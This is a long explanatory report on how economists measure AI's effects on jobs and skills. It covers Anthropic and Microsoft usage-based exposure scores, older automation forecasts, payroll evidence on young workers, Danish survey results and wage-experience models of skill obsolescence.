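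Anthropic estimates that the test would detect a difference of about one percentage point. Overall unemployment doubled in the Great Recession, and the test would have detected a similar doubling in the exposed group, from 3% to 6%. It would not detect a rise that affected every occupation equally, because it measures only the difference between groups.

A flat unemployment rate also doesn't show that skills have kept their value, because people whose skills become obsolete may stay employed, as the Flash programmers did.

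There was weak evidence that hiring slowed among workers aged 22 to 25. In occupations with no exposure, about 2% of this age group started a new job each month throughout the period. In the most exposed occupations, the rate fell by about half a percentage point from 2024. Its average since ChatGPT's release was 14% lower than in 2022, a barely statistically significant difference. There was no such fall among workers over 25.

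According to TechInformed, Anthropic corrected the chart of this result on March 8, three days after publication, because the labels for the two groups were swapped. The original chart therefore appeared to show that hiring had slowed in the occupations AI doesn't touch.

The result fits a payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found falling employment in the same age group. But Anthropic notes that the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or gone back to school. The exposed group also includes many programmers, and the technology industry was cutting back after its 2021–22 hiring boom. Exposed workers also earned 47% more on average than the others and were nearly four times as likely to have graduate degrees.

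### Microsoft's score

In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) built a score from 100,000 American conversations with Microsoft's Copilot between January and September 2024. They matched the conversations to O*NET's 332 "intermediate work activities", such as editing documents, rather than to its tasks. Many occupations share each activity, so one conversation can count towards dozens of occupations.

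They also classified each conversation twice, once for what the user wanted to do and once for what Copilot did. If someone asks for help with a faulty computer, the user is resolving a computer problem, while Copilot is advising someone on technology, which is a support technician's work. In 40% of conversations, none of the user's activities matched Copilot's.

For each activity *j*, an occupation's score adds up

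share test × *c* × *s* × *w*

The share test is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of use and 0 otherwise. *c* is the proportion of conversations in which Copilot completed the task, *s* is the proportion in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and *w* is the activity's importance to the occupation. For example, an activity that passes the share test and has *w* = 0.5, *c* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.5 adds 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the score. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate the score for each side of the conversation and average the two.

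The classification is imprecise. Tomlinson and colleagues compared a sample of the model's classifications with their own judgements using kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa averaged 0.51 between two people and 0.40 between a person and the model. People often disagreed because several activities could reasonably describe the same conversation.

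Both companies' scores are generally high for computing, office work and customer service, and low for manual work. The Microsoft scores correlate at 0.73 with the 2023 scores, so what people use AI for is close to what raters had predicted.

The two sets of scores differ in which jobs rank highest and in how exposure relates to pay. Microsoft's highest scores went to interpreters and translators, and sales jobs ranked close to computing. Its scores are almost unrelated to wages (a correlation of 0.13), whereas the workers Anthropic found most exposed are well paid. One reason is probably that Claude's users do a lot of programming. Another is that many low-paid jobs involve explaining things to customers, and Microsoft's method raises the score of every job that includes this activity.

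Since the paper first came out, the Bureau of Labor Statistics has begun using Microsoft's scores in its own categories of AI exposure. If these categories also start to influence its projections, agreement between the projections and records of AI use will no longer be independent evidence.

### Automating and complementary use

Handa and colleagues sorted conversations into five types. Two are automating: the user gives an instruction and takes the result, or only passes back error messages until the result works. Three are complementary: the user refines a piece of work with Claude over several rounds, asks for an explanation, or has Claude check work the user has done. Anthropic has repeated this for Claude's chat service, and Anthropic's January 2026 release gives these shares (some conversations fit neither group):

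| | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| of which a single instruction | 27% | 39% | 32% |
| Complementary | 56% | 47% | 52% |

In August 2025, people seemed to be quickly learning to hand over whole tasks to AI, but about half of the increase in this kind of use had disappeared three months later. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that complementary use then rose slightly again by February 2026.

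Part of the reversal may come from people moving to other products. Programmers have been shifting from the chat service to Claude Code, a tool that works on its own for long periods and reaches Claude through the API. Anthropic (2026) reported in its June release that the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so had one human prompt. If the people who delegate most leave the chat service, its records will show less automation even though people are automating more.

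The labels also describe how the user worked, not what happened to anyone's job. When a shop owner spends an hour refining an advertisement with Claude, the conversation counts as complementary, even though a copywriter may have lost a commission. Such cases are probably common, since 27% of the users in Anthropic's 2026 survey said that AI saved them money on services they would otherwise have had to buy. Conversely, a technical writer who tells Claude to format a document has automated a chore, and may now be worth more to an employer.

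Giving automating use twice the weight of complementary use therefore assumes that automating use does more harm. Tomlinson and colleagues caution against this assumption with the example of cash machines, which took over a core task of bank tellers. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and employed more tellers.

It may matter more which tasks AI takes over. In its January release, Anthropic worked out what would be left of each job if the tasks people use Claude for disappeared. Travel agents would no longer plan complex trips but would still sell tickets and take payments, while property managers would stop doing bookkeeping but still negotiate contracts. If employers reorganised the jobs this way, planning skills would become obsolete for travel agents, and negotiating skills might become more valuable for property managers. But this calculation assumes that employers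 stop paying people for any task that Claude can help with.

### How fast coverage has spread

Anthropic has tracked the spread of Claude use with the simpler measure from its first paper, the share of occupations in which people use Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. This share rose from 36% in the first sample to 49% by November 2025, or about 1.3 percentage points a month. It had barely changed by February 2026, because almost all the tasks in the new sample had already appeared in earlier ones.

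The early rise probably overstates the speed of change, because the 49% combines all the samples so far and a task that appears once stays counted. If a rarely used task had a 60% chance of reaching the minimum number of conversations in any one sample, a single sample would include 60% of such tasks and four samples combined would include 97%, even if nobody's use of Claude had changed.

The later plateau in coverage probably understates the growth in AI use. Each chat sample contained about a million conversations regardless of how many people were using Claude, so the task count measures the variety of use, not its volume. If everyone used Claude three times as much for the same tasks, coverage would stay the same. The count includes any task that people have tried at least a few times, so it will also level off while many tasks are still moving from occasional to routine use.

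Copilot's records also show use spreading to more activities. Between January and September 2024, the number of activities that made up three quarters of what users wanted to do rose from 20 to 28, and the average score rose almost every month. Most of the increase probably came from new users with different needs, because a separate analysis of the same service, which Tomlinson and colleagues cite, found that individual users' range of tasks narrowed over time.

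A later Microsoft study seems to show much faster growth, but the increase combines better AI with different users and a different classifier. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to conversations from February 2026 and gave computer and mathematical jobs a score of 0.64, compared with 0.29 for computer occupations in 2024. The newer data come from the version of Copilot that companies use within Microsoft's office software, where at least 82% of use is for work, and a different model classified the conversations. Comparing the two studies doesn't show how much each change contributed to the increase.

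Anthropic has also changed how it collects data for its own series. In its June release, it said that chat records no longer fully capture how people use AI, because so much use has moved to long sessions in which Claude works alone. It therefore replaced the week-long samples with continuous sampling at a higher rate. With more records, more rare tasks will pass any fixed minimum, so a rise in coverage after this change would not be comparable with the earlier rise. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's index page still listed June 26 as its last update.

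Agents also make it harder to say what counts as one use. Claude Code splits a piece of programming into many small requests, and Anthropic labels each one as a separate task. A few long sessions could therefore take a task past 100 uses, which would once have required 100 separate requests from people.

### One company's users

Any company's records reflect the people who choose its products. Computer and mathematical occupations employ only about 4% of American workers, but their tasks made up 37% of the conversations in Handa and colleagues' sample. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) repeated the analysis with a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and found that people used AI for at least three quarters of the tasks in only 0.4% of occupations, a tenth of the figure from Claude. Some of the difference may come from sample size, since a smaller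 collection will miss more of the rare tasks.

Legal support workers, most of whom are paralegals, score 0.06 on the Microsoft measure, the same as construction workers' helpers. The newest scores based on judgement rank paralegals among the most exposed occupations. Both could be right. Mouchel and colleagues note that legal professionals rely on specialised services, which don't appear in a general chatbot's records. Similarly, Counts and colleagues saw programming fall as a share of Copilot use in 2025 and suggested that programmers were moving to tools built into their coding software. A chatbot's records can't show whether people have moved work to a better AI tool or stopped using AI for it.

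A score of zero is therefore hard to interpret. In 2023, raters judged that AI could speed up authorising drug refills and giving prescription information to pharmacies, but Anthropic has never seen anyone use Claude for this task. Pharmacies may use another product, the law may require a person to do it, or nobody may have connected the software yet. Only the last explanation implies that use is still to come, and it matters most for early warning.

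In April 2026, Anthropic began a survey of Claude users and linked about 9,700 answers to the respondents' use of Claude. The share of work that respondents said AI could already do alone was consistently higher than their occupation's observed exposure. These were frequent users, and 88% of them were men, so they probably overstate what is typical. They also reported what AI could do, not what they used it for.

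In the same survey, 57% said that AI had made their skills more valuable, and those who delegated most were the most likely to say so. This is some of the little evidence here about the value of skills, but it measures people's opinions of what their skills are worth rather than their pay. Anthropic acknowledges that enthusiasm for AI could explain some of the pattern, and that skills can fade even while people feel they are learning.

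Filtering by the 2023 scores matters little at present, because only 3% of Claude use is for tasks that scored zero. But those scores reflect what raters expected of AI in early 2023. If people start using AI for work that the raters thought it could not do, the filter will exclude that work however often it appears in the records. Newer scores would include it, but then observed exposure could rise because the ratings changed rather than because use did.

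## Exposure scores tested against employment

Long before ChatGPT, economists were scoring occupations by how easily a new technology could take them over. Two of those sets of scores are now old enough to compare with what happened to the jobs. Most of the jobs still exist, although some of the scores picked out occupations that grew more slowly. Researchers have since made the same comparison for generative AI. In the United States, employment of young workers has fallen in exposed occupations, and economists disagree about how much of the fall AI caused.

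### A quarter of American jobs

In the 2000s the worry was offshoring, because the internet had made it possible to send office work abroad as well as factory work. Blinder (2007), in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, scored 817 occupations from 0 to 100 by how easily their work could move abroad. The scores depended mainly on whether the work has to be done at a particular U.S. location and whether it needs face-to-face contact with the customer. Programmers and data entry keyers scored 100, while lawyers and farmers scored 25 or less, the range Blinder treated as impossible to offshore.

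From this ranking he estimated that 22–29% of American jobs were potentially offshorable or would become so within a decade or two. He expected only a fraction of these jobs to leave and did not estimate how many. He assigned the scores by his own judgement. He had tried to calculate them from O*NET but gave up, partly because O*NET records that a job involves dealing with outsiders without separating face-to-face contact from phone calls and email.

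In *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, Ozimek (2019) compared Blinder's offshorability scores with job growth over the following decade for 414 occupations and found no relationship. According to a press report in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019), Ozimek had data for 26 occupations in the most offshorable category. Of these, 15, including actuarial work, gained jobs and 11, including data entry, lost them. Together the 26 lost fewer than 200,000 jobs in ten years.

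Blinder had still correctly identified work that people could do from a distance, but employers mostly gave it to Americans at home. The share of employed Americans who work at home rose from 3.3% in 2000 to 5.2% in 2017, and over the last decade of that period it rose most in the occupations that Blinder rated most offshorable. Ozimek wrote the report for Upwork, a website for hiring remote freelancers, which has an interest in good news about remote work. But the figures on job growth and home working come from the Census Bureau, so there is little reason to doubt them on that account.

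### Forty-seven per cent

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) adapted Blinder's approach to study automation. With a group of machine learning researchers, they read the O*NET descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each one as fully automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on those labels and on nine O*NET ratings of things computers were bad at, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation. Those at 0.7 or above counted as high risk, and they employed 47% of American workers.

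Frey and Osborne tested their model by training it on half of the 70 labels and having it predict the other half. It scored almost 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This shows only that the labels follow a pattern, since nobody could yet check whether they were right. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, doubt that some of them were. Frey and Osborne had labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although their O*NET tasks include interviewing staff and interpreting how well an organisation is doing. The share of workers at high risk also depends on the cut-off. In Coelli and Borland's recalculation, it falls from 64% with a cut-off of 0.5 to 31% with a cut-off of 0.9.

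Frey and Osborne wrote that they had not tried to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated. They described 47% of jobs as potentially automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". But they also wrote that computers were likely to replace the high-probability occupations "relatively soon", and many readers took the figure as a forecast. *Oops* (2022), from the Washington think tank ITIF, says they estimated that technology would probably eliminate 47% of jobs in 20 years.

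The exposure score has predicted employment poorly. Coelli and Borland found that employment in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4% between 2013 and 2018, compared with 10.9% in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The number of personal care aides, one of the high-risk occupations, grew from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

The ranking of occupations by risk predicted employment growth somewhat better than the headline figure did. When Coelli and Borland used the full range of probabilities instead of the cut-off, they found that riskier occupations grew more slowly. Most of that relationship disappeared once they controlled for an older classification, which sorts jobs by whether the work is routine and whether it is mental or manual. Routine office and sales jobs grew by about 1%, and the other groups by 11–12%. The probabilities therefore added little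 to what economists could already have predicted from the older classification.

A later set of scores from the OECD, which put 14% of jobs at high risk of automation, gave a similar result. According to the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), employment still grew by 6% in the riskier half of occupations between 2012 and 2019, compared with 18% in the safer half. The scores ranked occupations fairly well, but a plain measure of routine work might have separated the two halves just as well, as it did in Coelli and Borland's data.

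### Declines that began earlier

An occupation can also shrink after receiving a high score for reasons that are older than the technology. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, or BLS, followed 27 occupations that well-known writings on robots and AI had used as examples of jobs in danger. Together they grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, slightly more than employment as a whole. Individual occupations varied enormously:

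| Occupation | Change in jobs, 1999–2009 | Change in jobs, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −37% | −51% |
| Computer programmers | −30% | −41% |
| Heavy truck drivers | −1% | +9% |
| Customer service representatives | +23% | +32% |
| Interpreters and translators | +193% | +49% |
| All occupations | +11% | +7% |

Most of the fall in telemarketing jobs between 2008 and 2018 probably has causes older than the recent advances in AI, since the occupation had already lost more than a third of its jobs in the previous decade. A 2008 prediction that AI would eliminate telemarketers would still have seemed half right by 2018. The number of interpreters and translators rose by half in the same years, even though machine translation improved greatly.

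The BLS article also compares the popular reading of the 47% with past job losses. An occupation that loses 47% of its jobs in 20 years shrinks by a little more than a quarter per decade. Between 1999 and 2018, only 9% of jobs were in occupations that shrank by a quarter or more per decade.

### Payroll records since ChatGPT

The most influential test of exposure to generative AI, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses payroll records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. The records show who is employed each month, their age and their job. The August 2026 update of the paper follows a fixed group of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month.

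Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into fifths by exposure, mainly using the ratings that GPT-4 produced for Eloundou and colleagues in 2023. They found no sign of mass job losses. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. In the two most exposed fifths of occupations, employment of this age group fell by about 11%. In the other three fifths, it rose by about 10%. For every 100 young workers in each group at the start, there were 89 in the exposed occupations at the end and 110 in the less exposed ones. If the exposed group had kept pace, it would also have had 110. It had 89, and

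1 − 89/110 = 0.19

so employment was 19% lower than it would have been. The 19% is easy to misread as a fall in jobs. The actual fall was 11%, and the rest of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Because 57% of these young workers were in exposed occupations to begin with, the losses and gains almost cancelled out, and total employment in the age group fell by about 2%.

Older workers showed no comparable gap. In firms that Brynjolfsson and colleagues could follow from 2018, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The gap was 5 points for those aged 26 to 30, and for every older group the difference was between −1 and +3 points. Only the difference for the youngest group was statistically significant. A general slump in exposed occupations, such as the one in technology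 after 2022, would be expected to hurt 40-year-old programmers too, so the result for older workers is one of the stronger pieces of evidence in the paper.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell in both groups of occupations, by at least as much in the exposed ones. Hiring rates also fell everywhere, but further for young people in exposed jobs.

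Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked the result with five other exposure measures, including Felten and colleagues' ability scores and Microsoft's Copilot scores. With each measure, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by 10–13%. This agreement doesn't rule out causes other than AI, because most exposure scores put office work near the top, so anything else that hurt young office workers would show up with all of them.

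A sharper test uses Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. The fall in young people's employment was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate work. An occupation one standard deviation higher on this measure lost about 10 percentage points more of its young workers, while complementary use made no clear difference to young workers' employment. The labels "automating" and "complementary" are only a rough guide to what happens to jobs, but it is hard to see why interest rates or the pandemic would have affected the automating occupations most.

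The gap has widened, though by less than the headline figures suggest. The first version of the paper, in August 2025, reported a 13% relative decline, and the latest reports 19%. The 13% came from a statistical model that allowed for changes affecting a whole firm, while the 19% is the plain comparison worked out above. The same plain comparison gave 15% in July 2025. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that the model's estimates still point the same way but have become more sensitive to how they set it up.

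### Interest rates, the pandemic and education

Several other things happened to young office workers at about the same time as ChatGPT, and critics have proposed most of them as explanations. One way to judge these is to compare occupations that differ in AI exposure but are alike in the rival factor. For workers aged 22 to 25, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report these differences in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths:

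| Factor taken into account | Difference (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for interest rates changes almost nothing in the table. Iscenko and Curto Millet blame higher rates for the fall in advertisements for exposed jobs, and higher rates could explain a fall in employment too. But the occupations most sensitive to rates tend to be ones such as construction, which have little exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

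This reply is good but incomplete, because its measure of sensitivity to interest rates is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out. The measure may therefore understate how much the 2022 rate increases affected software and finance. They get similar results when they exclude technology firms or computer occupations, which partly addresses this concern.

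The trends before ChatGPT are a harder problem. Early in the pandemic, young people's employment held up much better in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. The exposed group's relative employment rose by about 13 points from its 2018–19 level to a peak in mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the first 13 points of the fall, which brought the group back to its old level by November 2022, to the end of the pandemic boom. They argue that a return to normal would have stopped there, whereas the group fell another 17 points.

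By these figures, the exposed group lost ground at about 5 points a year both before and after ChatGPT's release, so the employment data alone contain no obvious break in late 2022. The case for AI as a cause rests on the decline continuing after it should have ended. When it should have ended is uncertain, because the pandemic may have permanently changed the demand for young office workers. Lambert and Schindler, for example, argue that remote work has made firms less willing to take on beginners. Remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and hiring in their data, which come from online professional profiles and job advertisements, but for little in the payroll data.

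Adjusting for education changes the employment gap the most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halves, and chance could just about explain what remains. In their alternative sample of firms, which starts in 2021, the same adjustment shrinks the gap from −19 to −6 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The pandemic's disruption of schooling may have left students less well prepared, and employers of graduates may have noticed. In that case, the education-adjusted figure is closer to the truth. But generative AI may be best at the kind of knowledge universities teach. The graduate share then partly measures exposure to AI, and adjusting for it removes some of the effect the researchers are looking for. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures, 9 and 18 points, as the ends of a plausible range.

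They also found that, among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, young people's employment fell in the most exposed and rose in the least exposed. A problem confined to graduates would not produce this pattern. In occupations where more than 70% have a degree, young workers' employment fell overall and exposure made little difference. AI does not easily explain this second result, although almost all of these occupations are fairly exposed, so there are few unexposed ones to compare them with.

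A general slowdown in hiring could also explain the gap. When few people leave their jobs and few firms hire, the people hurt are those who don't yet have a job, and people in exposed occupations tend to start work later, after college. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that they find a similar gap among jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, whose entry into work follows a more similar pattern in exposed and less exposed occupations.

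### Smaller gaps in national surveys

The ADP clients in the study are larger than the average American employer, and their workers are in more exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the American Community Survey, a yearly Census Bureau survey, for 2022 to 2024. Among young workers, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll data and 2 points in the survey, which is within the survey's margin of error.

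The gap in professional services, information and finance was similar in the two sources, at 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. In education, health and public administration, exposed young workers did 7 points worse than the others in the payroll data but 25 points better in the survey.

Flaws in the survey figures may explain part of the difference. The Census Bureau changed its population estimates for 2024 to count immigrants better, and advises against comparing totals across years where possible. Counting survey respondents without the bureau's adjustments raises the gap from 2 points to 5, still far from 13. Tucker (2026), a Census Bureau study of government employment records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, found a similar pattern by age and by industry exposure to AI. So the pattern seems real in white-collar industries, but the 19% is probably too high for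 the country as a whole.

Some young people may also have moved to employers outside the sample. If a graduate who would once have joined a bank joins a start-up with eight employees, the payroll data record a lost job but the national survey doesn't. A skill that small firms still pay for isn't obsolete. New business registrations have been well above their pre-pandemic level, so such moves could be happening on some scale.

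A fall in hiring that mostly affects people at the start of their careers could leave the unemployment rate of exposed occupations unchanged, because surveys assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A graduate who has never worked as a programmer doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. This could explain why unemployment surveys seem to contradict the payroll study. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), cited in a Brookings review of the research, found that unemployment had risen less among workers in exposed occupations than among others, and Massenkoff and McCrory found almost no change in the gap.

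The Budget Lab at Yale tracks how quickly the mix of occupations in the United States is changing. Brookings reports that the mix has changed at about the same pace in the past three years as it did after 1984, when computers were spreading through offices, and after 1996, when the internet was spreading, and that it did not speed up after ChatGPT. This is good evidence against a general upheaval, but weak evidence about beginners. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample, 57% of them were in exposed occupations, and employment among those exposed workers fell by 11%. Multiplying these figures gives a loss of about 0.6% of all workers, too small to stand out in a measure of the whole workforce.

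### Chatbot users in Denmark

The strongest evidence that AI has had little effect comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to government records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time. In all 11 occupations, their earnings and hours did not change relative to those of similar workers, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 1%.

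This design has an advantage over the American study because it compares people by whether they use AI instead of by what raters think AI could do. But a survey of people with jobs is a poor way to learn about people who weren't hired, and they make up almost all of the American gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that studies of adoption must account for differences between firms that take up AI and firms that don't, and that a firm may change its hiring in anticipation of AI. The Danish data also end in 2024, before AI agents came into wide use at work.

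The Danish and American results can both be right. In the American payroll data, too, people who already had exposed jobs mostly kept them, so a survey like the Danish one might have found little effect in the United States. This does not settle how much of the fall in American hiring was due to AI.

### Are the entrants' skills obsolete?

Even if AI caused a good part of the fall in hiring, it would not follow that what young people learn at college has become obsolete, because pay hardly changed. In their payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries between more and less exposed occupations at any age. Starting pay for young recruits shows no clear relationship with exposure either.

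Pay may be slow to react, though. Employers rarely cut starting salaries, and when a recruit is worth less to them than the going rate, they can choose not to hire. The figures also leave out bonuses and shares, which are largest in the most exposed, best-paid occupations. And if firms now hire only the strongest applicants, average starting pay could hold steady even though an ordinary applicant would earn less than before. So skills could be becoming obsolete while pay holds steady, though steady pay isn't evidence that they are.

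Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach, and makes tacit knowledge, which comes with practice, more useful. An invented example shows how this could hurt only the young. A beginner's codified knowledge is worth $50,000 a year to a firm, and the beginner has no other kind. An experienced colleague has the same codified knowledge and another $50,000 worth of tacit knowledge. AI then reduces the value of the codified part by 20% and raises the value of the tacit part by 20%:

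| | Codified | Tacit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner, before | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Beginner, after | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Experienced worker, before | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Experienced worker, after | $40,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 |

If the starting salary stays at $50,000, the firm stops hiring beginners and keeps its experienced staff. In this case a skill has become obsolete for both groups, but only beginners' employment falls. Steady employment among older workers therefore doesn't show that their textbook knowledge has kept its value.

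The payroll data offer some support for this account. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. But the measure of codified knowledge mainly reflects how much schooling a job requires, and its link with employment loses statistical significance once the researchers control for the share of graduates. The link between tacit knowledge and older workers' employment remains after this adjustment.

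Firms could also stop hiring beginners for a while even if the beginners' skills keep their value. An employer who expects AI to change a job next year may wait until the uncertainty passes before filling it. An employer short of money may cut recruitment first because it is easier than dismissing people.

AI may also reduce demand for beginners without making their skills obsolete. Firms have often paid beginners partly for simple work and partly as an investment in people who would be valuable later. If AI takes over the simple work, beginners no longer cover the cost of training them, and a firm may prefer to recruit experienced people from its competitors. What beginners learned at college may still be necessary for becoming an expert, so if every firm stops training beginners, experienced workers will eventually become scarce and their pay will rise.

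## Inferring obsolescence from the wage return to experience

Pay is the most direct place to look for skill obsolescence. Pay data show how much more people earn as they gain experience, though not what each skill is worth. Since the 1970s, economists have tried to infer obsolescence from this wage return to experience, because each extra year of work should add less to pay if old skills keep losing value. Most of the evidence predates generative AI and comes from the spread of computers.

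### The Mincer equation

Most studies start from an equation that the economist Jacob Mincer developed. Rubinstein and Weiss (2007), in *Post Schooling Wage Growth*, call it perhaps the most widely estimated equation in economics:

ln(pay) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × schooling + *b*₂ × experience + *b*₃ × experience²

Researchers fit the equation to data on many workers' pay, schooling and experience. Because it uses the logarithm of pay, the coefficients are roughly percentages. *b*₁ is how much more people earn for each additional year of schooling, given the same experience. *b*₂ is how much pay rises with a year of experience at the start of a career. *b*₃ is usually negative and measures how quickly that gain shrinks. *b*₀ is the log pay of someone with no schooling or experience.

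After *X* years of work, one more year adds about *b*₂ + 2*b*₃*X* to log pay. If *b*₂ is 0.06 and *b*₃ is −0.001, an extra year adds about 6% at the start, 4% after ten years and nothing after thirty, when pay peaks.

Real careers look broadly like this. Rubinstein and Weiss studied white American men between 1964 and 2002. In their first decade of work, pay grew by about 50% for high school graduates and about 80% for college graduates. Later in their careers, average pay changed little.

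If skills lose value faster, each extra year of experience raises wages by less, and the curve of wages against experience flattens. Researchers therefore compare these curves between occupations, subjects of study or periods, and treat a flatter one as a sign of faster obsolescence.

### Learning against obsolescence

Deming and Noray turned this idea into a formula. In year *t* of a career, a worker earns

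pay = *w* × (*H* + (*t* − 1)*a*) × (1 − *D*)^(*t* − 1)

Here *w* is what the career pays for a unit of skill, *H* is the skill the worker learned at school, and *a* is how much the worker learns each year on the job. *D* is the share of the career's tasks that are new each year. First-year pay is *w* × *H*. After that, the middle term grows as the worker learns, and the last term shrinks as old tasks disappear.

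Suppose two workers both have *w* = 1, *H* = 1 and *a* = 0.1, but one is in a slow-changing career (*D* = 0.02) and the other is in a fast-changing career (*D* = 0.06). In year 11, both have had ten years of learning, so the middle term is 2 for each. The slow-changing career pays 2 × 0.98¹⁰ = 1.63 and the fast-changing one pays 2 × 0.94¹⁰ = 1.08.

| Year of career | Pay if *D* = 0 | Pay if *D* = 0.02 | Pay if *D* = 0.06 |
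|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| 11 | 2.00 | 1.63 | 1.08 |
| 21 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.87 |

Ten years of experience raise pay by 63% in the slow-changing career and by 8% in the fast-changing one, where pay peaks in year 7.

The formula probably exaggerates the difference because it reduces the value of everything a worker knows by the same factor, however recently they learned it. Under the formula, a technique learned in year 10 has lost ten years' worth of value by year 11. If each year's learning instead started at full value and then faded at the rate *D*, year-11 pay would be 1.73 in the slow-changing career and 1.31 in the fast-changing one.

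Nobody has measured *D* directly either. Deming and Noray use their skill turnover score instead, but that score sums changes across many skills, whereas *D* is a share of tasks. They can therefore test whether pay grows more slowly in careers that change faster, but not whether pay growth follows the formula.

### Fast obsolescence or slow learning

A flat pay curve can also mean that people learn little at work. The worker in the fast-changing career above learned 0.1 a year and lost 6% a year. Suppose another worker loses only 2% a year but learns 0.055 in the first year, slowing to 0.013 in the tenth. The two earn exactly the same in all eleven years. Such a slowdown is realistic, since people tend to learn most when a job is new.

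Rosen faced the same problem in the 1970s and could only put a lower limit on the rate of loss. A study of American careers, published in De Grip and Van Loo's volume on skills obsolescence, found that people with more education acquire new skills faster and lose old ones faster. The two effects partly cancel out in their pay, which makes both even harder to detect.

Deming and Noray avoid some of this problem by measuring how fast careers change from job advertisements, separately from pay. They can then check whether the pay curve is flatter in the careers that change fastest.

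### Graduates in fast-changing fields

They gave each college major a skill change score based on the jobs its graduates hold between the ages of 23 and 26. Computer science scored 4.06, engineering 3.52, history 2.69 and education 1.84. They then compared the pay of graduates aged 23 to 50, using 2009 to 2017 data from a large Census Bureau survey.

| Who earns more | Lead early in career | Lead at age 50 |
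|---|---|---|
| Computer science and engineering majors, over other majors | 45% | 33% |
| Business majors, over other majors | 38% | 20% |
| Majors with a score one standard deviation higher | 30% | 20% |
| The same, leaving out education majors | 52% | 16% |

One standard deviation is about the gap between computer science or engineering and a general subject such as biology or English. Education majors make up only 9% of the sample but affect the result a great deal, because most become teachers and schools pay teachers on fixed scales that rise with service. Their pay would keep growing even if their skills were losing market value.

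The direction of the result is more certain than its size. An earlier version of the paper, *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work* (Deming and Noray, 2018), reported that the return to applied STEM degrees fell by more than half in the first decade of work. In the published version, the earnings lead of computer science and engineering majors fell by about a quarter over roughly 25 years.

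Some of this fading could happen without any obsolescence. Suppose engineers leave college with skill worth 1.45 and historians with skill worth 1, and both learn 0.1 a year and lose nothing. The engineers earn 45% more at first, but 22.5% more in year 11 and 12.5% more in year 27, because the same 0.45 gap is a smaller percentage of a larger salary. This decline is bigger than the one in the data.

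In that example, though, the engineers' lead in dollars would stay the same, while Deming and Noray find that the actual lead shrinks. Technical and business majors earn far more than science and social science majors in their mid-twenties, but much of that advantage is gone by age 40. Part of the reason is that many science majors go to graduate school and earn more later. Obsolescence probably explains some of the fading too, but the pay data don't show how much.

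Missing earnings data could also distort the result, because graduates in general subjects are more likely to still be studying or working part-time in their twenties. In the paper's online appendix, Deming fills in the missing earnings under various assumptions, some of which strongly favour the other majors. The earnings advantage of computer science and engineering majors still fades, but the results for business majors are less robust.

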